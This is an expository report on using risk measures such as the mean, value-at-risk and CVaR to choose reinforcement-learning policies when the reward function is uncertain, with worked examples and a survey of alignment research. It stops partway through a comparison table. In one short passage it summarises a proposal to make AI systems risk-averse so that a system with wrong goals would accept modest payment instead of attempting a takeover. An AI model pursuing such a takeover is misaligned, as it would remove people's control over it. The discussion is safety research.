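# Risk measures as definitions of caution when the reward function is uncertain

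## What is being scored: one policy under many possible reward functions

A risk measure is a rule that turns an uncertain quantity into a single number. Banks use risk measures to decide how much capital to hold against a portfolio, and engineers use them to compare designs without knowing what storms or floods a structure will face. Machine learning researchers also use them when an agent does not know which goal it should pursue.

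In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a reward function, which expresses the goal by assigning a number to what the agent does. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness. The return is the total reward the agent collects over time, usually with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less, and the expected return is its average over everything that chance decides. If designers knew the correct reward function, they could choose the policy with the highest expected return. When several reward functions remain possible, the same policy can have a different expected return under each, and which policy has the highest can depend on which reward function is correct.

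This problem is a general one. In *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, Rockafellar (2007) explains that a decision under uncertainty yields a random variable instead of a number, so the optimizer must first reduce that variable to a number. The simplest way is to use one best guess about the unknown and ignore the other possibilities, which Rockafellar says "puts all the eggs in one basket". Standard practice with language models comes close to this, since developers train a single reward model (a neural network that predicts human approval) and optimise against it as if it were the truth.

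Taking reward estimates at face value can produce a policy that does worse than choosing at random. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2024) simulates a choice among three options, where the worst option also has the noisiest reward estimate and so may look like the best. Over 1,000 simulated sets of estimates, policies that took the estimates at face value had a 39% chance of doing worse than a uniformly random choice, compared with 0.15% for policies that allowed for the noise.

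### Where the distribution over reward functions comes from

Evidence about a reward function is usually indirect. In inverse reinforcement learning, a person demonstrates a task and an algorithm infers a reward function that would explain the behaviour. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) points out that infinitely many reward functions usually would. One of its test cases is a small grid of white and red cells, where the demonstrator reaches the exit through white cells only. The route suggests that red is worse than white, but not by how much. It also contains no information about the top right of the grid, where the demonstrator never goes and where the shortest way out crosses red.

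Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning keeps the competing reward functions and gives each a probability. It multiplies each function's prior probability by the probability that a demonstrator with that reward function would have behaved as observed, then rescales the results to sum to one. In the model that Brown and colleagues use, the demonstrator can make mistakes but is more likely to choose better actions. The posterior distribution usually has no simple formula, so they drew 2,000 reward functions from it and gave them equal weight. Their method works equally well with a prior learned from earlier tasks, or with a posterior that treats a hand-written reward function as evidence of what its designer intended.

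For language models the usual evidence is a comparison. A person sees two responses, y and y′, to the same prompt x and picks the better one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard assumption in this literature, the probability that the person prefers y is

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)])),

so a wider gap in reward makes the choice more predictable. Developers fit a reward model to many such choices. The usual reward model then outputs one number per response, and *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing methods that do better, objects that this neglects the uncertainty left over from training on a finite dataset.

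One remedy is the Laplace approximation. The method in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) first finds the best-fitting parameters of the reward model, then puts a bell-shaped distribution around them that is wide in the directions the data constrain little. To keep the computation manageable, it does this only for a final component of about 512 parameters on top of a frozen language model.

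A cruder remedy is to train several reward models and use the variation in their scores as a measure of uncertainty. Banerjee and colleagues trained ten on the same data with the same settings and had them score the same responses from 1 to 20. For the response that human raters had accepted, the median variance across the ten models ranged from 3.81 on ordinary chat prompts to 5.14 on safety prompts, a typical standard deviation of about 2 points. Some of this variation is harmless, because a model that scores everything two points higher still ranks responses in the same order. The difference between the accepted and rejected responses' scores varied less across models, with a mean variance of 2.37 on chat prompts and 0.09 on reasoning prompts. The models therefore disagree about which response is better and by how much, but far less than their raw scores suggest.

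Weighting each member of such a reward-model ensemble equally produces a makeshift reward distribution, but models that share training data can also share mistakes. A proper posterior has a related limit, since at most one of the candidate reward functions is correct, and possibly none is. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their method makes a policy robust to the agent's uncertainty about what it has learned, but they do not claim that it guarantees safety.

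### Why each policy has a return profile

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the field, lists four things that can be uncertain: the parameters of the reward model, the probability that one response beats another, the ranking of models and the value of a policy. The choice between policies depends on their values, and the uncertainty in those values takes only a little algebra to derive from a distribution over reward functions.

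Suppose that the environment has finitely many states and actions and that the agent knows how it works. For every pair of a state s and an action a, count how often a policy takes action a in state s, on average, and give a visit at time t the weight γ^t. These discounted counts form the policy's occupancy vector, u. Now write the rewards for the same pairs, in the same order, as a vector R. Regrouping the sum over time into a sum over pairs gives

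E[Σₜ γ^t R(sₜ, aₜ)] = Σ₍s,a₎ u(s, a) R(s, a) = u·R.

Expected return is therefore linear in the reward vector. The occupancy vector depends on the policy and the environment and stays the same whichever reward function is correct.

With γ = 0.9, a cleaning robot's discounted counts always add up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Suppose its policy gives 8 of these to vacuuming carpet and 2 to crossing an unfamiliar red floor, so that u = (8, 2). If carpet is worth 1 per visit and the red floor is worth nothing, the expected return is 8. If the red floor is delicate and each crossing is worth −10, the same behavior has an expected return of 8 − 20 = −12.

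The list (8, −12) is the policy's return profile over these two reward functions. In general, for candidates R1 to RN, the return profile is

X = (u·R1, u·R2, …, u·RN),

together with the probability of each candidate. A risk measure U takes this profile as its input and gives back a score, U(X).

The reward function can be a complicated neural network, because its outputs for all the pairs still form a vector. The same algebra covers a language model that answers one prompt at a time. Banerjee and colleagues treat the probability of each combination of prompt and response as one entry of a policy vector π, so the expected reward is R·π.

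Two consequences of linearity matter for the rest of this report. First, the average of a return profile equals the return under the average reward function, because the average of u·R is u times the average of R. Second, mixing policies mixes their return profiles in the same proportions. If an agent tosses a fair coin once at the start to choose between two policies, its expected return under each reward function is the average of the two policies' expected returns.

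When the uncertainty is instead about how the environment responds to actions, the occupancy vector changes from one candidate environment to the next, and the algebra above no longer applies. In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) study this problem with known rewards and call it the most difficult case. Even finding the policy with the best average return over a fixed set of candidate environments is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently. Results about risk measures for uncertain environments therefore need checking before anyone applies them to uncertain rewards.

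### Not knowing the reward is different from bad luck

A return profile shows uncertainty about the reward function but not uncertainty from chance events. Each entry is the policy's average return under a different reward function, taken over dice rolls, slippery floors and the randomness in a model's own outputs. Researchers call uncertainty from chance events aleatoric and uncertainty from lack of knowledge epistemic.

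A policy can carry risk from chance without any risk from uncertainty about the reward function, or the reverse. Suppose a policy wins or loses 10 on a coin toss under every candidate reward function. Any single run is a gamble, but the return profile is zero throughout, so uncertainty about the reward adds no risk. Now suppose a policy always takes the same action in an environment without chance, and that action is worth 10 under one reward function and −10 under another. All of the risk comes from not knowing which reward function is correct. Running the second policy many times does not reduce this risk, because the same reward function is correct every time.

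Han, He and Liu (2025), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, apply an inner risk measure to random outcomes and an outer risk measure to uncertainty about the model. In their example, a policymaker wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5% of earners but does not know the true distribution of incomes. The average income of the poorest 5% is the inner measure. The policymaker can add an outer measure by calculating that average for each candidate distribution and then looking at the worst half of the results. Pooling all the candidates into one distribution and taking its poorest 5% gives a different objective. For return profiles, the inner measure is the plain average, and the choice of caution is the choice of outer measure. Benyamine and colleagues also average over trajectories first and then apply a risk measure over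 the unknown parameters.

Most work on "risk-sensitive" reinforcement learning concerns only the inner layer, according to Han and colleagues, so readers need to check which layer a paper addresses. Han and colleagues knew of only one earlier study with an outer risk measure, but they overlooked Brown and colleagues, who had applied one over reward functions in 2020.

The same confusion can arise in research on language models. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) aims to prevent toxic text by optimising a risk measure over the text that a model generates. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) extends this to a single model whose caution users can adjust after training. Both focus on the outputs that a given scoring rule ranks worst. This is useful if the rule is right and bad outputs are rare, but it doesn't protect against a rule that scores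 the wrong things highly. Banerjee and colleagues deal with uncertain rewards, but they use "risk" more narrowly to mean the probability that optimisation produces a policy no better than the one it started from.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) treats the reward as a random variable, as an outer measure requires, but applies the risk measure to each response separately and then averages over responses. This can give a different answer from scoring the whole policy, because it does not account for which responses' rewards are high or low together. Suppose that one reward function gives response A 10 points and response B none, while another does the reverse. A policy that produces each response half the time earns 5 on average under both reward functions, so its return profile has no spread and its worst case is 5. But each response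 has a worst case of 0, so a worst-case rule applied to each response separately gives the policy 0.

*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows for unknown rewards as well as unknown dynamics, but its objective applies the risk measure at every step, with a new draw from the posterior each time. Each return in a return profile instead uses one reward function from start to finish.

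### Four axioms for a score

A rule that turns profiles into numbers could in principle be anything. The best-known attempt to narrow the field consists of four axioms, and a risk measure that satisfies all of them is called coherent. For a score U that the agent maximises, where X and Y are return profiles over the same reward functions, they are:

- Monotonicity: if X is at least as high as Y under every reward function, then U(X) ≥ U(Y).
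- Translation invariance: U(X + c) = U(X) + c for any constant c.
- Positive homogeneity: U(kX) = kU(X) for any positive number k.
- Subadditivity of the risk −U: U(X + Y) ≥ U(X) + U(Y).

The axioms come from finance. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed the four properties and called measures that have them "coherent". A survey by Föllmer and Weber (2015), *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, credits that work with starting the theory of monetary risk measures. Here X is the future value of a financial position, and the risk −U(X) is a capital reserve, the money an institution must set aside to make the position acceptable. Each axiom is then a rule about reserves. A position that does at least as well as another in every scenario needs no larger reserve. Adding a million in cash lowers the reserve by a million, and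 doubling the position doubles the reserve. Two positions together need no more than the sum of their separate reserves, because gains on one can cover losses on the other. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, by Majumdar and Pavone, applies the idea to robots by imagining an agency that demands a deposit before a robot may operate. To do this, it first has to assume that all costs are in money.

Whether axioms designed for bank capital suit reward functions is a separate question, and each axiom raises its own difficulties, but some of their effects are easy to see. Training a language model usually involves a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. This penalty is the same whichever reward function is correct, so it lowers every entry of the return profile equally, and under translation invariance it lowers the score by the same amount. By linearity, an agent that tosses a coin to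 choose between two policies has a return profile that is the average of theirs. Homogeneity and subadditivity together imply that this profile scores at least as high as the average of the two policies' scores.

Most risk measures in use also have a property outside the four, which Benyamine and colleagues list as law invariance. It means that the score depends only on the returns and their probabilities. If two reward functions are equally likely, swapping a policy's returns under them does not change its score.

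Sign conventions and symbols vary between papers. Here higher is always better. Majumdar and Pavone write the axioms for costs, where higher is worse, so the inequality in their version of subadditivity is reversed. Several risk measures also use a tail level α, which here means the share of reward functions, counted from the worst, that the score takes into account. A smaller α is more cautious. Brown and colleagues write 1 − α for this share, so their α = 0.95 corresponds to α = 0.05 here.

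### Three policies and ten reward functions

A small example helps to compare the candidates. An agent has ten possible reward functions, R1 to R10, each with probability 0.1, and must choose one of three policies. The expected returns of each policy under these reward functions are as follows.

| Policy | Under each of R1 to R8 | Under R9 | Under R10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bold | 12 | 12 | −40 |
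| Middling | 8 | 1 | −3 |
| Steady | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If R10 is the correct reward function, Bold earns −40 on average for as long as the agent follows it, and if any other is correct, Bold earns 12. The −40 is therefore not a loss that occurs on one run in ten.

Monotonicity cannot settle the choice, because no policy is at least as good as another under every reward function. Bold beats the other two policies under R1 to R9 and loses to both under R10. Middling beats Steady under R1 to R8 but loses to it under R9 and R10. Mixing policies adds options but doesn't remove the conflict. For example, a fair coin toss between Bold and Steady earns 8 under R1 to R9 and −18 under R10.

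## The case for taking the average

The simplest score for a return profile is its mean, which weights the return under each reward function by that function's probability:

U(X) = E[X] = p₁X₁ + p₂X₂ + … + pₙXₙ.

In the example with ten reward functions, Bold has a mean return of 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × (−40) = 6.8. Middling has a mean return of 0.8 × 8 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 6.2, and Steady has a mean return of 4. An agent that maximises the mean therefore chooses Bold, even though Bold returns −40 if R10 is correct. Decision theorists call such an agent risk-neutral, because the spread of the returns does not affect its choice.

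Since expected return is linear in the reward, a risk-neutral agent doesn't need the return profile. It can average the reward functions first, then plan as if it were certain the average is correct. For example, if the cleaning robot's two reward functions are equally likely, their average assigns −5 to the red floor, and the robot's policy has a return of 8 − 10 = −2.

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this fact to simplify planning. They wanted the policy with the smallest expected loss compared with the best policy for whichever reward function is correct. Searching for it directly is difficult, but they proved that the optimal policy for the mean reward function is the answer. The best achievable return under each reward function does not depend on what the agent does, so minimising the average shortfall is the same as maximising the average return.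 (They state the result for many ways of combining losses from different starting states, although the proof holds only when the losses are added together.)

Uncertainty still matters to a risk-neutral agent, but only because the agent might learn something. Suppose it could find out whether R10 is correct before choosing. It would pick Steady if so and Bold if not, for an average of 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.2. That is 4.4 more than the average for always picking Bold, so the agent should be willing to give up as much as 4.4 to find out. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes when nothing worth learning remains. If some policy has no average shortfall in each environment under consideration, the policy for the mean reward function is optimal under every remaining candidate.

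### From independence to the average

Utility is a numerical measure of how good an outcome is. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) divides the arguments for maximising expected utility into two kinds. Some appeal to practical benefits in the long run, and others to axioms of rational choice.

The long-run argument for taking the average is weak here because it relies on good and bad luck cancelling out over many independent bets, and a mistake about the reward function doesn't cancel out that way. The argument is stronger for a developer who deploys many agents on unrelated tasks, as long as the agents' errors are also unrelated.

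The argument from axioms applies even to a choice made only once. Its main premise is the independence axiom of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected utility theory. Under this axiom, an agent that prefers A to B should also prefer a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise to the same lottery with B in place of A. This should hold whatever C is, because C is equally likely in both.

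Some cautious rules violate this axiom. Suppose policy P earns 0 under R1 and 10 under R2, while policy Q earns 1 under both. A rule that scores each policy by its worst return chooses Q. If we add a third reward function under which both policies earn −5, both worst returns become −5, and the rule treats P and Q as equally good even though their returns under R1 and R2 have not changed.

People violate the axiom too. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Both choices offer the same exchange, an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million, and within each choice the remaining 89% pays the same under either option. Clatterbuck and colleagues take such results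 as evidence that people rarely maximise expected utility. Defenders of the axiom reply that it describes how an agent should choose, whatever people usually do.

Even an agent that accepts independence need not maximise its mean return. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem only requires it to maximise the average of some utility function, which may give each extra unit of return less value than the one before. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to value money and computing power in this way, using the utility function 1 − exp(−αw), where w is wealth and α here sets the degree of caution. Such a system could prefer $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing. This is meant to make a system with the wrong goals accept modest payment instead of attempting a takeover that might fail. A reply in the research organisation's newsletter, also called Forethought,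 points out that this kind of risk aversion is compatible with maximising expected utility. The proposal concerns resources, not uncertain reward functions, but applying the same formula to a return profile leads to entropic risk.

Deriving the plain mean requires one more premise, that the agent should be indifferent between two options if they have the same expected return under every candidate reward function. This premise comes from the economist John Harsanyi. His 1955 aggregation theorem combines different people's utilities into a measure of social welfare, but the same mathematics applies to candidate reward functions.

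To see how the theorem works, take two equally likely reward functions and three policies. A earns 10 under the first and 0 under the second, B earns 0 and 10, and C earns 5 under both. Tossing a fair coin to choose between A and B gives an expected return of 5 under each reward function, just as C does, so by Harsanyi's premise the toss is as good as C. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the toss is worth the average of what A and B are worth, so C must be worth that average too, with no bonus for being safe. Repeating the argument for other mixtures shows that the score must be a weighted sum of the returns.

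An agent that prefers C to both A and B must reject one of these premises. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that the axioms apply to every agent. The axioms assume preferences over arbitrary lotteries, and some of those lotteries may make no sense if there is no limit on what an agent may care about. That is less of a problem in this example, because an agent can toss a coin between two policies.

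Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights either. They equal the probabilities only if all reward functions use the same scale, but any score that compares returns across reward functions has a similar problem.

### Putting the caution in the prior

Someone can defend the mean without defending Bold. If Bold seems reckless, perhaps the reward distribution is too optimistic. Raising the probability of R10 from 10% to 12%, and shrinking the other probabilities in proportion, puts Middling ahead by about 6.0 to 5.8. Keeping the original probabilities but lowering Bold's return under R10 from −40 to below −46 also puts Middling ahead. On this view, caution belongs in the prior distribution over reward functions, and the scoring rule should stay as it is.

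The prior matters most in situations that the agent knows little about. Ramachandran and Amir suggest several priors for different kinds of task, including a bell curve centred on zero for tasks where most states have little effect on the reward. If the demonstrations provide no evidence about a floor, its average reward under that prior is zero, and a risk-neutral robot will cross it to save time. A prior with a long tail of very negative values would lower the average and keep the robot away. Such a prior makes sense because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large and unfamiliar change is more likely to make things worse than better.

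Brown and colleagues compare a vacuuming robot that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern with a car that detects an unfamiliar object in the road. They think the car should be more careful, and they let the user set a risk tolerance for each application. A defender of the mean can reply that a collision is far worse than a badly cleaned floor, so the rewards should already make the car more careful. A separate caution setting might count the same danger twice.

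Stuart Armstrong makes the general argument in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021). "Goodhart" refers to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become a worse guide once someone optimises it. Armstrong argues that anyone who recommends a worst-case rule needs a reason to expect it to work better, and that the same reason can be used to improve the reward distribution. The agent can then weigh the danger against other things, which a worst-case rule does not allow.

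Armstrong's *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* gives an example of how taking the average can produce very cautious behaviour. An agent has a budget of 1,000 to spend on 1,005 things that people might care about. It knows that people care about five particular things and about 100 of the rest, but not which 100. Some of the uncertain ones cost 40 times as much to improve. If the return is the average level of everything people care about, the agent favours the five known things and spends almost nothing on the expensive ones. Armstrong then makes the return depend on the lowest level among the things people care about. Once about 40 of the uncertain things are expensive, the chance that people care about at least one of those is more than 98%, so the agent has to look after all 1,005. It still averages over reward functions, but each one now heavily penalises neglecting anything people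 care about.

A reader's comment on *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* describes a harder case, in which an opponent lays landmines where a vehicle is most likely to go. The danger then depends on how the driver chooses a route, so the driver needs game theory as well as probability, and planning for the worst distribution of mines may be the right approach. An uncertain reward function doesn't usually involve such an opponent.

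### When the reward distribution is wrong

A cautious prior helps only if it is roughly right about rare disasters, and those are hard to sample. Suppose an extra reward function has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and gives Bold a return of −100,000. It lowers Bold's mean by about 10, which makes Bold worse than doing nothing. But an agent that draws 2,000 reward functions independently from the distribution has about an 82% chance of missing it. Defenders of the average can fairly reply that any other score calculated from the same sample would miss it too.

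Abram Demski raises a broader objection in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). If optimising one slightly wrong reward function is dangerous, optimising an average of several may also be dangerous, because the average is itself a slightly wrong reward function. The average would be the right target if the distribution were accurate, but the world is much more complicated than any distribution an agent could use.

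Demski also points out that the agent may sacrifice return under the correct reward function even when that function is one of the candidates. Suppose returns under every reward function range from 0 to 1 and the correct one has probability w. A policy that earns 0 under the correct reward function and 1 under all the others has a mean of 1 − w. If w is less than one half, this is higher than the mean of w for a policy that earns 1 under the correct reward function and 0 under the others. Bold similarly loses heavily under R10 but gains under other reward functions.

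In the discussion below the essay, Armstrong replied that the agent will usually avoid such a sacrifice if returns fall steeply whenever something essential is missing. Demski agreed that such assumptions help, and added that reward functions learned from the same data should often agree, which would make it hard to do terribly under one while doing well under the rest. He wasn't convinced this would be enough.

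*Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that the best policy for the mean reward function may be inconsistent with the demonstrations, because the mean includes many reward functions that fit them poorly. A defender of averaging would then blame the distribution for giving those reward functions too much weight. A compromise is not in itself a mistake, though. Middling has the highest mean once R10 has a probability of 12%, even though it is not the best policy under any of the ten reward functions.

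### The optimizer's curse

So far the means have been exact. In practice an agent has only estimates, and choosing the policy with the highest estimated mean also selects for overestimates. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses this problem for decisions in general. If three options are equally good, and each estimate is right on average but has random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the three estimates is too high by 0.85 on average.

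The average disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their 2007 correction puts it at 0.54 when the true values are 1 apart, compared with 0.22 in the original paper. In that case, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time. The disappointment grows with the number of options, reaching about 2.04 with 30 equally good ones, and training a policy involves choosing among far more than 30.

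If all the estimates are equally noisy, the agent may still choose well but expect too much from its choice. It chooses worse when some estimates are noisier than others, as in the simulation by Banerjee and colleagues, where the worst option had the noisiest estimate.

The defenders' answer is to correct the estimates before comparing them. If the true values of similar policies follow a bell curve with mean m and variance τ², and an estimate y has error variance σ², then the corrected estimate is

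m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (y − m).

Noisier estimates move further towards m. Suppose that m = 0 and τ² = 1. An estimate of 3 with error variance 4 becomes 0.6, while an estimate of 2 with error variance 0.25 becomes 1.6. The agent now chooses the option with the lower original estimate, although it is still risk-neutral. If the prior is right, the options it chooses will on average be worth what it expects.

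This correction needs values for m and τ². Hierarchical Bayesian analysis can estimate the prior from the whole group of options. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used this approach, as did a paper that Gelman co-wrote a year later. A proper posterior over reward functions already includes such a correction, but an equally weighted reward-model ensemble may not. Demski's essay adds that an agent can learn to correct its estimates by comparing earlier ones with what happened, but that this offers little protection in extreme cases it has rarely met. Strong optimisation tends to lead to those cases.

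### Whose attitude to risk should count?

An agent usually acts for someone else, whose attitude to risk may differ from the one implied by taking the average. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two diners who agree on how good two restaurants are and on the chance of getting a table at each, but choose differently because only one is willing to gamble. They suggest that an AI agent should copy its user's attitude to risk if it is a proxy for that user. If it is more like an off-the-shelf tool, they suggest that developers should set its attitude to risk or keep it within limits.

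A defender of the mean might try to account for the user's attitude by having each candidate reward function give a lower reward to gambles the user would dislike. This works for gambles on chance events, such as whether a table will be free. It works less well for the gamble in Bold, because an ordinary reward function scores what the agent does, not the chance that the agent has the wrong reward function. If a user would accept a lower average return to avoid being badly misunderstood, no single candidate can express that preference, and the agent can respect it only by using a score other than the mean.

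## The case for a threshold: value-at-risk and guaranteed quantiles

Someone who hands a task to an agent may care less about the average return than about a promise, such as "this policy will earn at least 5 with 95% probability". Value-at-risk, or VaR, is the largest return for which such a promise holds. For a tail level α,

VaR_α(X) = the largest x such that P(X ≥ x) ≥ 1 − α.

When α = 0.2 in the example with ten reward functions, Bold's VaR is 12, because it earns 12 with probability 0.9 and the required probability is 0.8. Middling earns 8 with probability exactly 0.8, so its VaR is 8, and Steady's is 4. The agent chooses Bold, as it would if it maximised the mean. If α falls below 0.1, the agent can no longer disregard R10. The scores become −40 for Bold, −3 for Middling and 4 for Steady, and the agent chooses Steady.

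Middling's score of 8 depends on a convention. Exactly 20% of the probability lies below 8, so any number from 1 to 8 could count as the 20% quantile. The definition above uses the upper end. Using the lower end would give Middling a score of 1 and rank it below Steady.

VaR fixes a probability and asks for a return. Its twin fixes a return c and asks for the probability of falling below it. The two are equivalent in the sense that

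VaR_α(X) ≥ c exactly when P(X < c) ≤ α.

The condition on the right is a chance constraint, which engineers commonly use to require that a design fail only rarely. With a target of 5, Bold misses with probability 0.1, Middling misses with probability 0.2, and Steady always misses. With a target of 4, Steady never misses and becomes the best choice. A small change in the target can therefore matter as much as a large change in α.

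### What a threshold offers

The first attraction of VaR is that people can understand it without knowing any risk theory. Banks have used it for decades, and under Basel II, an international agreement on bank capital, the reserve for a bank's trading depended on its VaR at the 99% level over ten days. A bank can also check its VaR by counting the days on which it loses more than that amount. The guarantee is weaker for an agent with an uncertain reward function, because only one reward function is correct and there are no repeated outcomes to count. "With 95% probability" then describes the agent's beliefs, so the reliability of the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the reward distribution.

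The second attraction is that VaR needs no estimate of how bad the worst cases are. Changing Bold's return under R10 from −40 to −4,000 leaves its VaR at α = 0.2 unchanged. This is also the main objection to VaR, since a threshold rule can accept a catastrophe as long as it is unlikely enough. But the worst cases are often the ones that an agent knows least about. Kou and Peng (2014), in *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk*, argue that the tail of a loss distribution is so hard to estimate that a good measure shouldn't depend heavily on its exact shape. They give the example of a person deciding whether to walk down a street. There is a tiny chance that a car will kill the person, and if that counts as an infinite loss, any average that includes it is infinite too. The person should then never go out, which is absurd. (One could reply that people do cross streets, so they must not treat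 the loss as infinite.)

Kou and Peng also answer the objection that VaR does not measure losses beyond the threshold. They propose the median shortfall, the median loss in the tail. In the notation used here, the median of the worst share α is the VaR at α/2, so someone worried about the worst 10% of reward functions can use the VaR at 5%. They add that the tail average can also fail to reveal large losses, since it hardly changes if a loss becomes ten times as large and about a tenth as likely. This reply is only partly convincing, because the average does change when a loss grows and its probability stays the same, whereas the median may not.

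The third attraction is robustness to the choice of model. Kou and Peng fitted two models to the daily returns of the S&P 500 share index from 1980 to 2012. Both allowed volatility to change over time, but one assumed normally distributed shocks and the other allowed more extreme ones. For a portfolio worth $1 million, switching from the first model to the second raised the average of the worst 1% of losses by $4,317 and their median by $3,070. The median's advantage was smaller for more extreme losses. The average moved by 118% more than the median for the worst 3% of losses, but by only 29% more for the worst 0.5%.

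Whether this is an advantage depends on what the extreme values are. Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2015), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, object that large losses in finance and insurance are real events, not errors in the data. Insurers may even measure large claims more accurately than small ones, because they examine the large ones more closely. Emmer and colleagues therefore prefer to define robustness in terms of small measurement errors across the whole distribution, and by that definition the average of the tail is robust too.

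If nine reward models score a response favorably and the tenth gives it −40, the tenth may have learned something spurious, or it may be the only one to detect a real danger. Kou and Peng's argument is stronger here than in insurance because the −40 is a prediction rather than an observed loss. However, discarding the score is safe only if the tenth model is wrong.

VaR also has its own instability, because a quantile can jump when there is a gap between possible returns. Kou and Peng reply to critics that such jumps affect only isolated levels of α, and none if the distribution is continuous. But a distribution of ten equally likely returns isn't continuous, and its quantile can jump at every multiple of 0.1, the levels people are most likely to pick. If the probability of R10 rises from 10% to 10.1% and the other probabilities shrink in proportion, Middling's VaR at α = 0.2 drops from 8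 to 1.

### Searching for the policy with the best quantile

Calculating the VaR of one policy is easy once its return profile is known. Finding the policy with the highest VaR is much harder. Delage and Mannor (2010) studied this problem in Markov decision processes, the standard model of an environment with states, actions and chance, under the name percentile optimisation. The agent looks for an occupancy vector u and a return y that

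maximise y subject to P(u·R ≥ y) ≥ 1 − α.

Brown and colleagues note that maximising VaR is NP-hard when rewards are uncertain, which is one of their reasons for using a different measure. Given N equally likely reward functions, the agent must choose a fraction α of them to ignore, then find the policy with the best worst-case return under the rest. The second step is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The first step is hard because the number of possible choices grows rapidly with N. With ten reward functions and α = 0.2, there are 45 ways to choose the two to ignore. With 2,000 reward functions and α = 0.05, there are more than 10^170. Clever algorithms can skip most of these choices, but no known method does so efficiently in every case.

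One way around the difficulty is to use VaR only to check a policy produced by another method. Brown and colleagues describe earlier work by Brown and Niekum that does this for inverse reinforcement learning. The method bounds how much worse a given policy might be than a baseline, but it does not search for a better one.

If a policy's return is computed under 59 reward functions drawn independently from the posterior, the lowest return is a lower bound on the VaR at α = 0.05, with 95% confidence. This VaR is the 5% quantile of the policy's return. Each computed return has at most a 95% chance of exceeding it, so the chance that all 59 do is at most 0.95^59, or about 4.85%. More draws make the bound less pessimistic. With 2,000 of them, the 84th lowest return is a lower bound with the same confidence.

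Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning usually samples reward functions with a random walk, so successive draws are similar and the agent needs more of them than it would if they were independent. The policy must also not depend on the draws used to check it. An agent that compares many policies on the same sample and keeps the one with the highest bound will tend to pick a policy that looks better on that sample than it really is, just as it does when it maximises an estimated mean. Checking the chosen policy on fresh draws avoids this.

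### When the rewards are Gaussian

The search becomes tractable if the reward vector R is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how uncertain each reward is and how the rewards vary together. The return u·R is a weighted sum of the entries of R, so it is also Gaussian, with mean m = u·μ and standard deviation s = √(uᵀΣu).

Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable, and let z be the number that such a variable exceeds with probability α. A Gaussian return falls below m − zs with probability α, so

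VaR_α(X) = m − zs.

For α = 0.05, z is about 1.645. If α is at most one half, z is not negative and the score is a concave function of u, so every local maximum is a global maximum. The constraints on u are linear, so standard software can find the best policy, which makes this the tractable case of percentile optimisation.

Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst share α. It has the same form when returns are Gaussian. Write X = m + sZ, where Z is a standard normal variable with density φ. The worst share α consists of the cases where Z is below −z. Since the integral of tφ(t) from minus infinity to −z equals −φ(z), the average of Z over those cases is −φ(z)/α, and

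CVaR_α(X) = m − [φ(z)/α] s.

For Gaussian policies, VaR and CVaR both subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean, so choosing between them only means choosing the size of that multiple. At α = 0.05, the multiple is about 2.06 for CVaR and 1.645 for VaR. CVaR at 5% therefore ranks these policies in the same order as VaR at about 2%.

Suppose the cleaning robot knows that carpet is worth 1 per visit and bare floor 0, but its belief about the red floor's value has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. A shortcut gives 8 discounted visits to carpet and 2 to the red floor, for a mean return of 8 and a standard deviation of 4. A longer route gives 5 visits to carpet and 5 to bare floor, for a certain return of 5. The robot takes the longer route if the multiplier on the standard deviation is above 0.75. Under VaR this happens when α is below about 0.23, and under CVaR when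 α is below about 0.53.

The equivalence fails when the return profile has a long tail on one side. The table applies the Gaussian formula for VaR at α = 0.2, where z is about 0.84, to the three policies in the running example.

| Policy | Mean | Standard deviation | Gaussian formula | Actual VaR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bold | 6.8 | 15.6 | −6.3 | 12 |
| Middling | 6.2 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 8 |
| Steady | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

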